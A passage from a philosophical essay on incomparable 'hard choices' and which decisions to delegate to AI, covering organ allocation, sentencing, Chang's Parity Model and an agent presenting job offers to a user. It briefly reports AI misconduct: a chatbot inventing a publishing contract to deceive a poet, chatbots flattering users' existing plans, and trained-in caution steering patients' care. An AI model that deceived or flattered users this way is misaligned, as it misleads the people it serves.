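Tasioulas (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, defends some of this variation. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, calls unwanted variation in people's judgements "noise" and thinks algorithms can reduce it. Tasioulas replies that the three sometimes overlook how many values are at stake. For example, they treat a bail decision as a prediction of whether the accused will abscond or reoffend, and leave out how serious the charge is and how detention would affect the accused's dependants. If such values are incomparable, much of what looks like noise may be acceptable variation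 among eligible options. He grants that treating like cases alike also matters, but doubts that there is always one best balance between consistency and allowing such variation. On this view neither judge made a mistake, but the first burglar can accept that four years is a permissible sentence and still object that the other man got two.

The judges could avoid his objection if somebody committed once to a rule they all had to follow. Legislators could decide how much deterrence counts, just as the transplant network decides how much distance counts. Under such a rule, two patients with the same severity, distance and waiting time would have the same priority, no matter who was on duty when the liver arrived.

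This reply is good, but it greatly reduces what the commitment argument can support. Once a committee has set λ, software can rank the patients, and a doctor who reordered them to fit her own commitments would bring the inconsistency back. People would need to set the weight only once every few years, and software could make the thousands of decisions that follow. A fixed weight was objectionable in Mara's case because a designer had settled something she could have settled for herself. Patients on a single waiting list need a common weight, so fixing one is acceptable if an authorized body sets it openly.

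A rule can't cover everything that matters about a child like Leo, who may be the only person his aunt's deaf son can talk to easily. Following a simple rule strictly would mean treating unlike cases alike. Rules also change, so two equally sick lung patients may have different priority if one needs a transplant before the emergency change takes effect and the other after.

A fair lottery is another way to treat people equally when neither of two rules is better. *Dynamic Pooling and Regional Participation in Deceased-Donor Organ Allocation* (2026) describes a method that could be used for this, although its own aim is to make sure that no region loses by joining a shared waiting list. The best policy that meets this condition may be a mixture of priority rankings, say 60 per cent of one and 40 per cent of another, which doesn't tell a hospital whom to call when a liver arrives. The paper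 shows that a single list can approximate the mixture as closely as desired if patients in some categories draw lots once, when they register, to determine which tier they join. Two similar patients have the same chance at the start, although one ends up ahead of the other.

Running such a lottery requires no commitment, and a machine could do it. But someone has to decide whether the mixture should be 60 to 40 or 50 to 50, and that may be as hard as choosing between the original rules.

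A lottery also seems much less acceptable in a courtroom. Few people would want a judge to draw lots between a two-year and a four-year sentence, even though the court's schedule may already have much the same effect. Perhaps they want somebody to answer for the sentence, which is different from wanting somebody to create a reason for it.

### Someone to answer for the decision

In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, Susienka (2026) argues that people sometimes have a right to a human decision when their life or liberty is at stake. Judges owe defendants, and doctors owe patients, what Stephen Darwall calls recognition respect, which people deserve simply because they are moral agents. To show it, someone has to endorse the decision for this particular person, knowing what it will mean for that person's life. An official who merely passes on an AI's output doesn't do this, even if the output is correct.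 Susienka also worries that people who hand such decisions over to AI may stop seeing themselves as responsible for their society.

Susienka's argument is convincing for sentencing, where a judge has to face the defendant, but it is harder to apply to allocating livers. When a formula ranks Ana second, nobody has looked at her case and decided against her. The same is true if a clerk works out the scores by hand, and treating patients consistently depends on not deciding case by case. Ana's own doctor can still explain the result and go on looking after her. Susienka's claim that "probability tells us nothing about any individual case" goes too far. A doctor would not show Ana more respect by ignoring a forecast that she had only weeks to live.

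Letting people override the software may not be enough. Susienka cites Karen Yeung's warning that they can become "moral crumple zones", blamed for a system they only partly control.

Susienka's argument doesn't depend on the choice being hard. She says explicitly that it applies even when experts agree that the AI is right, so it covers cases in which only one criminal sentence is permissible. Incomparability may still strengthen the argument, because in a hard case the judge can't tell the defendant, as she could in an easy one, that the reasons required this sentence. She has to admit that a shorter sentence would have been equally justified, and take responsibility for the difference.

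Tasioulas offers one argument that depends on incomparability and another that doesn't. The first is that people should make choices between eligible options because they "express and develop their tastes and characters" by doing so. This applies well to Mara, but a defendant shouldn't have to serve two extra years for the sake of a judge's character. The second applies to easy cases as much as hard ones, even if there is always a single correct answer. Patients may not mind if a machine diagnoses their cancer, as long as it is accurate, but Tasioulas thinks that replacing judges with robots would sacrifice a kind of reciprocity between citizens, even if the sentences were less biased. A robot couldn't answer for its decisions as a human judge can, and it might be unable to give the defendant reasons that he could understand.

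In *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz start from Chang's idea of parity but treat hard choices as political, because the people an AI system affects have different interests and different amounts of power. They use "commitment" to mean a pledge developers make to those people about how the system will operate. In Chang's terms this is closer to a promise, because it needs a recipient. That makes it more useful to Ana, who can hold a committee to a weight it has published but not to its private resolve.

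Dobbe and colleagues also want developers to make room for dissent, which they regard as the form of feedback particular to modern democracies. For example, a public comment on HRSA's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* describes an April 2026 letter, signed by seventeen patient organisations, opposing the emergency change. Pledges and dissent are just as valuable when a choice is easy as when it is hard. If developers have promised children priority, they owe it to them even if nobody found the question difficult.

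Tasioulas also values participation because it affirms that citizens are free and equal, a reason that again applies to easy questions too. But incomparability does affect what participation can properly settle. OPTN's *Update on Continuous Distribution of Livers and Intestines* invited the public to help rank the factors in a future liver score. A majority might prefer something unjust, and *Ethics of allocation of donor organs* suggests balancing ethical principles explicitly in case public preferences alone can't justify a policy. Kozlovski's 2022 paper answers this worry for options that are on a par. Each is already acceptable, so letting people's preferences decide between them doesn't confuse what people want with what is right.

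This seems to be the best reason to give incomparability a special role in public decisions, and it doesn't depend on created reasons. Kozlovski says the public's preferences reveal a group commitment, but they could settle the matter just as well without one. But they have to be combined carefully. If half the public wants λ to be 0.01 and the other half 0.04, the average is 0.025. Ana then scores 19.5, Ben 22 and Carl 21.5, so the liver goes to Ben, whom neither half would have put first.

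Kozlovski's 2023 essay gives incomparability a larger role, by making it the test of which decisions to delegate to AI. Kozlovski concludes that people should keep the choices in which no option is best, because these are their chance to shape their own lives. The same goes for a society that has to decide whether to put the worst off first or those who would benefit most. Kozlovski rejects two other tests. How much is at stake can't be what matters, because people already let AI systems trade stocks and drive cars. Whether a decision is personal can't be what matters either, because if there were a correct answer about which job suited someone best, it would be absurd for her to ignore it just because the decision was hers.

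This test gives a sensible division of labour for livers, since people would set λ and software would rank the patients. But if the stakes don't matter at all, it also implies that Mara shouldn't let her agent choose between two incomparable bunches of bananas. And it offers little to Ana as a patient. Whether a committee or an AI sets λ, she isn't the author of that part of her life, except through whatever say she had in the rule as one citizen among millions.

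## How must a decision be handed over for the person to commit?

Suppose the agent leaves the decision to Mara by sending a message that reads "Two job offers. Recommended: A. Tap to accept", and she taps while waiting for a bus. She made the decision without committing to it, and she doesn't know that the agent could have recommended B on equally good grounds. The case for leaving hard choices to people relies on their ability to commit, and whether Mara uses that ability depends partly on how the agent asks her.

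### A machine that stops at hard choices

Chang calls her design for handing over hard choices the Parity Model. She says a machine comparing two options today can reach only three useful results: choose A, choose B, or flip a coin because they are equally good. In a 2024 interview on Ben Yeoh's podcast *Then Do Better*, she proposes a fourth result, that the choice is hard. A machine that reaches this result flags the choice and waits for people to commit or drift. If they commit, the machine changes its algorithm by the smallest amount that makes their choice come out best, which turns the hard case into an easy one.

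Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* applies the design to hiring. Programmers give the machine criteria for a good employee. When two candidates are on a par, the machine prompts the hiring committee's members to say which values matter most in this case. Their answer determines who gets the job and influences how the machine ranks later candidates.

Suppose a company scores candidates for originality and reliability, and any weight on originality from 0.4 to 0.7 is permissible. Nadia scores (8, 4) and Owen (5, 8), the same scores as Mara's two offers, so the machine flags the choice. The committee commits to originality and hires Nadia. The smallest change that puts her ahead at every remaining weight is to drop all weights up to 4/7. A month later, the company must choose between Priya (7, 5) and Tom (5, 7). Before the change, the machine would have flagged this choice too, because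 Tom has the higher total at any weight below 0.5. Now Priya has the higher total at every remaining weight, so the company hires her without another committee meeting.

This saves time, but the machine has inferred a lot from one decision. Perhaps the committee chose Nadia because she had designed software for blind people and it wanted the company to stand for that. The smallest change would then be to leave the weights alone and give such work just enough extra credit to put Nadia ahead. Priya and Tom have never done such work, so the machine should still flag their case. Either change makes Nadia the right person to hire, so the machine can't tell from the decision alone which change to make, and has to ask the committee why it chose her.

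Chang mentions in the interview that the committee may drift instead of committing, but she sets that case aside. If the committee drifts, the machine should presumably change nothing, since the committee hasn't decided what matters more. But a machine that receives only a name would treat drifting as a commitment and so rank Priya above Tom.

The project is still small. Chang leads it with the roboticist Nick Hawes, and the logician Kit Fine is helping with the mathematics. The UK AI Security Institute's *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced* lists it among the recipients of seed grants of up to £200,000 for a year's work. According to the Oxford Faculty of Law, the team is using simplified "toy" models. It is also prototyping an app that asks people about a choice, works out whether it is hard, discusses the values at stake and invites them to commit. The team doesn't appear to have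 published results yet. In February 2026, Chang told Cherwell that the change was necessary but would be expensive.

The model would also need a way to avoid interrupting people unnecessarily. Cheng, in *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, reports that Chang's examples of hard choices include whether to eat cereal or a doughnut. An agent that flagged every choice like this would interrupt Mara over what to have for breakfast, so she would need to tell it which kinds of choice she wants to see.

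### Do people make up their own minds?

The Parity Model relies on the committee to supply something the machine lacks, but if the machine also recommends a candidate, the committee may just repeat the recommendation. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) describes a hiring experiment with 528 people. Participants picked candidates for 16 jobs from equally qualified white, Black, Hispanic and Asian men (University of Washington, *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds*, 2025). Without AI, or with neutral AI, they picked white and non-white candidates at equal rates. With racially biased recommendations, they chose the favoured candidates up to 90 per cent of the time (*BiasLab*, 2026). HR Dive reports that people matched the bias of a moderately biased AI and were only slightly less biased than a severely biased one.

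This is worrying for hard choices because the candidates were equally qualified. A recruiter may notice a bad recommendation when the recommended candidate is worse than the others. Wilson's participants had no such warning, and a committee choosing between Nadia and Owen would have none either. A participant might reasonably have used the recommendation to break a tie, so any single pick was defensible and the bias showed only across many picks.

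*Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people were less likely to adopt moral advice from an AI if it justified the advice badly. This tendency offers little protection in a hard choice, because an AI can justify either option well. The paper also cites a finding by Luettgau and colleagues that people say they follow an AI's advice on careers, health and relationships after talking to it for 20 minutes.

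An AI adviser can also push many people in the same direction. In *Directional AI Advice* (2026), researchers randomly gave some patients access to a chatbot and estimated that using it made a patient 27 percentage points less likely to receive a prescription and 16 points more likely to have a diagnostic test. They attribute the direction of these effects to the caution that developers train into chatbots. A patient and a doctor still took part in each decision, but the overall result resembled that of a fixed weight.

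The best evidence on the other side is *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026). The researchers entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some discussed the decision with a chatbot, some with another participant, and some with nobody. Average donations were £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice. These differences were not statistically significant, even though people rated the chatbot as much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers.

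One possible explanation is that the chatbot adapted to the people it was advising. When the researchers asked the model directly how to divide the money, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation, it suggested giving £36.70 on average, almost the same as the human advisers. It also affirmed what people were already planning in 87 per cent of conversations, compared with 47 per cent for human advisers. Everyone who received advice had written down a preference beforehand, and that preference strongly predicted what they gave. Writing it down may have helped them resist the advice, but the experiment can't show this because nobody received advice without first writing down a preference.

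An agreeable agent creates a different problem, because reading so much agreement could easily lead Mara to mistake a passing thought for something she stands behind. If she mentions that she is leaning towards A because it sounds more impressive, the agent may respond with several paragraphs about how well A suits her. In Maier's experiment, the chatbot wrote an average of 525 words per conversation, compared with 65 for a human adviser.

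The layout of a message can also favour an option. Levitt's virtual coin toss influenced what people did about real decisions, although they knew the result carried no information about their lives, so a pre-ticked box or a place at the top of the list might also influence their choices.

An option that Mara can't take might also influence her choice. In *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, Valkanova (2024) discusses "phantom decoys", which are unavailable options that beat one of the real options but not the other. Biased decision-makers more often select the option that the decoy beats. Valkanova describes this family of effects as well established, including among human recruiters. A+, the version of A with a slightly higher craft score, would be a phantom decoy if A's employer had offered it and then withdrawn it. By mentioning A+, the agent could make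 Mara more likely to take A without saying anything false or recommending anything.

### The illusion of opting

Ji (2026) names the more general problem in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*. Ullmann-Margalit used "opting" for big, irreversible decisions that a person knowingly faces. Ji argues that AI can make people seem to opt while weakening their ability to question how the options came to look the way they do. People can be under this illusion even when they have plenty of options and feel no pressure. For example, they might accept one ranked suggestion after another and drift into a career that they appear to have chosen.

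One of Ji's two examples is a security guard in Guangdong who wrote poems in his spare time. Over several months, a chatbot praised his poems, told him it was negotiating a publishing contract with an advance of 100,000 yuan, and sent him to meet an agent who would sign it. Nobody came, because the chatbot had invented the contract. The other example is a student who chooses computer science because AI seems to make the degree valuable, while AI is also automating the entry-level jobs the degree used to lead to.

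Neither example isolates the illusion very well. The guard was deceived in an ordinary way, and knowing the truth about the contract would have saved him. The student may just have made a reasonable bet that turned out badly. Mara at the bus stop is a clearer case. Everything the agent told her about the jobs could be true, and both jobs are good. Her only mistake is thinking that the agent had found the answer and she only had to confirm it.

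Ji wants AI systems to state what prediction can't settle, disclose the values behind a recommendation, and keep alternatives visible until a person does something irreversible. Ji also wants institutions to keep lasting records of the assumptions behind a recommendation and give people a way to recover if it fails. People with well-informed friends can treat an AI's advice as one opinion among several, Ji adds, but it may be the only guidance others get. So an agent shouldn't excuse a slanted message by saying that Mara can ask someone else.

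These recommendations aren't based on an experiment, and one would be hard to design because someone who has opted and someone who has drifted may act the same way. But they take little effort to follow, and most would be sensible even if the illusion proved rare.

### Helping someone commit

An agent that avoided all influence would have to say almost nothing, which wouldn't help Mara either. Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, accepts Chang's account of commitment and describes two ways an AI could help a person commit. It could discuss the options with her until she comes up with a will-based reason of her own, or it could write something in which she finds a reason and adopts it. In Villiger's example, someone choosing between medicine and philosophy reads in an AI's text about pursuing truth regardless of its practical use, and decides to become someone who does.

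Villiger argues that if a person considers a reason the AI suggests and endorses it, the reason becomes hers, even though the AI supplied the words. Villiger accepts that the AI would have made the commitment for her if she had asked what to do and simply committed to the answer. Porsdam Mann and colleagues, whom Villiger cites, make a similar point about doctors and patients who use language models to discuss treatment.

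That seems right, since people often take their ideals from novels or teachers without anyone doubting that the ideals are theirs. But Villiger's description of the second method is puzzling. He says the person must "identify" a reason in the text that wasn't already among her given reasons, yet on Chang's account there is no such reason until she wills it. It would be more accurate to say that the AI supplies a fact about an option that she could make her reason.

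Someone then has to select the candidate thoughts. Villiger assumes for the sake of argument that the AI is unbiased, but the hiring experiment shows what can happen when it isn't. If the agent offers Mara five inspiring thoughts about craft and one dutiful thought about her family, she may sincerely endorse one about craft, but the agent will still have strongly influenced which job she takes. So the agent should ask for her own thoughts first, and any it adds should support both jobs about equally well.

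It can do this without being bland. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026), 121 people read advice from three AI advisers on eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a close friend's birthday or prepare for a work presentation. The researchers first measured each person's values. The first adviser appealed to those values and recommended the option they favoured. The second recommended the same option for other reasons. The third appealed to the person's values but recommended the opposite option. When choosing whom to ask, people picked the third adviser 40 per cent of the time and the other two about 30 per cent each.

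The participants may have wanted advice that starts from what they care about and still challenges them. Mara's agent could give her such advice about both jobs. Her family is a reason for B, but the higher pay in A might let her visit them for longer. Her craft is a reason for A, but in B she might have apprentices to teach. The experiment tested whose advice people would seek, but not whether that advice helps them decide, and the preference weakened when they considered giving the advisers new tasks. They also became warier as the AI's role grew, rejecting all three advisers in 12 per cent of choices when the task was only to consult one, and in 38 per cent when the adviser would act on their behalf.

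### What the agent has to do

Mara can't commit in response to a hard choice if she thinks it is an easy one, so the agent first has to tell her that it found neither job better. It should then describe what each job offers in enough detail for her to find something to commit to, such as "four days a week at the bench, under someone who builds violins" rather than "Craft: 8".

The message should contain no recommendation, pre-ticked box or total, because a total computed with a fixed weight also ranks the jobs. One job still has to be listed first, so the agent can randomise the order and tell Mara that it did. The order will still influence her, but if she takes the first job without thinking, she will do no worse than if she had flipped a coin, and the agent won't push all its users the same way.

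She also needs time. But if the agent stops and waits too long, both job offers expire, which amounts to turning them down. So it should tell her the deadline, ask the employers for more time if she wants it, and agree with her on what to do if she hasn't answered by then.

The agent shouldn't press the user to commit, either. Chang says in the podcast interview that most people who write to her about their hard choices can't commit. She advises them to drift deliberately, by "dipping your toe" into one option to see whether they can commit to it. She did this herself when she went into law, which was financially safer than philosophy, and found that she couldn't stand behind being a lawyer. A user who had to name a commitment before an app let her finish would just learn to invent one.

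Finally, the agent needs to record how she decided, since it can't work this out by watching her. In *How to prevent AI from taking over the world*, Chang (2021) describes commitments as internal acts of will that behaviour doesn't fully reveal. In Villiger's example, someone who commits to tennis over football will keep playing tennis, as she would if she had always preferred it, and someone who drifts into tennis may play football next week, as she might if she were indifferent.

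The record matters when the agent later finds Mara two new jobs, C (7, 5) and D (5, 7). The table shows how the agent should treat them, depending on how she came to take A.

| How Mara took A | What the agent should change | The choice between C and D |
|---|---|---|
| She committed to her craft in general | It drops weights on craft up to 4/7 | It proposes C and asks if her commitment still holds |
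| She committed to building violins | It gives credit to jobs that involve violins | Still hard if neither job does |
| She drifted | Nothing | Still hard |
| She tossed a coin | Nothing | Still hard |
| She isn't sure | Nothing | Still hard |

The last row follows from how much harm each mistake does. An agent that mistakes a commitment for drifting only asks Mara a question she has already answered. The opposite mistake is much worse, so the agent should assume a commitment only when she has clearly made one. Even then, she may have misread herself, as Chang's would-be painter Jane did, or changed her mind since, so the agent should check with her before it relies on the record.

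### An exchange with Mara

On Monday the agent writes to Mara that it has two job offers for her, that it can't find either better overall, and that both are open until Friday at five. It describes a typical week in each job and what she would give up by taking it. It adds that a random draw put B first. Then it asks what she thinks of them before saying anything more.

Mara says she is leaning towards A because her friends would be impressed. The agent asks whether she would want that to be her reason in a year, and what she would miss about B. She says she would miss Sunday lunch with her parents, and that she doesn't really care about impressing anyone. Now she has no idea what to do, and asks the agent for help.

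The agent suggests that Mara could become someone who makes instruments that outlast her if she takes job A, or someone her nephews know well if she takes job B. It says these are only suggestions and she might find a better one herself. Mara thinks about them for two days. On Wednesday night she writes that thinking about her nephews made her feel guilty, but thinking about the violins kept her awake. She will take A because she wants to learn to build a violin properly.

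Mara may have committed to A, or she may have been tired of deciding. The agent asks whether, if A fell through tomorrow, she would want it to accept B or look for another workshop that builds violins. Someone who had chosen A without committing to it might be happy to take B. Mara answers that she would want to look for another workshop. Her answer doesn't prove that she has committed, since she might have discovered what she wanted all along, as Frankfurt would suspect. But the agent learns from it what her decision was about. It accepts A, records her reason in her own words, and notes that it mentioned making instruments before she did. It leaves the weights on craft and family unchanged.

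The exchange took four short messages from Mara and two days of thought, which is reasonable for choosing a job but far too much for choosing a can of soup.

### Does a person who drifts add anything?

Suppose Mara had instead written on Friday afternoon that she couldn't commit to either job and would take A because it had the shorter notice period. On Chang's account, she would have created no new reason and added no value to A. If her agent had picked A at random, she would have the same job and still not have settled what matters to her.

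She did at least decide what should break the tie, even though she doesn't stand behind the result. The agent could have used the notice period, her parents' wishes or a random number, and nothing it knew about her made one of these the right basis for selecting. Making that decision herself has some value, but she could have made it just as well by telling the agent to accept whichever job was easier to leave.

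She also knows that she drifted, so she can treat A as an experiment, as Chang treated law, and watch for signs of whether she can commit to it. If the agent had chosen A and presented it as the better job, she would have had less reason to watch. But she would have known just as much if the agent had tossed a coin and told her so. A drifter who taps "accept" without reading contributes even less, because she doesn't learn or decide anything.

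Drifting is more serious when other people have to live with the result. An official who drifts into a decision about someone's liberty doesn't own it in the way Susienka requires. Job applicants also seem to care about having a person involved. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, asked 1,919 American job seekers to choose between hiring systems, and human involvement mattered more to them than any procedural feature, such as a right to appeal. But an applicant can't see whether the recruiter thought about her application or followed the machine's suggestion, as many of Wilson's participants did. The recruiter, unlike a random number, can still be held to account afterwards, but that is a poor substitute for an applicant who wanted somebody to consider her.
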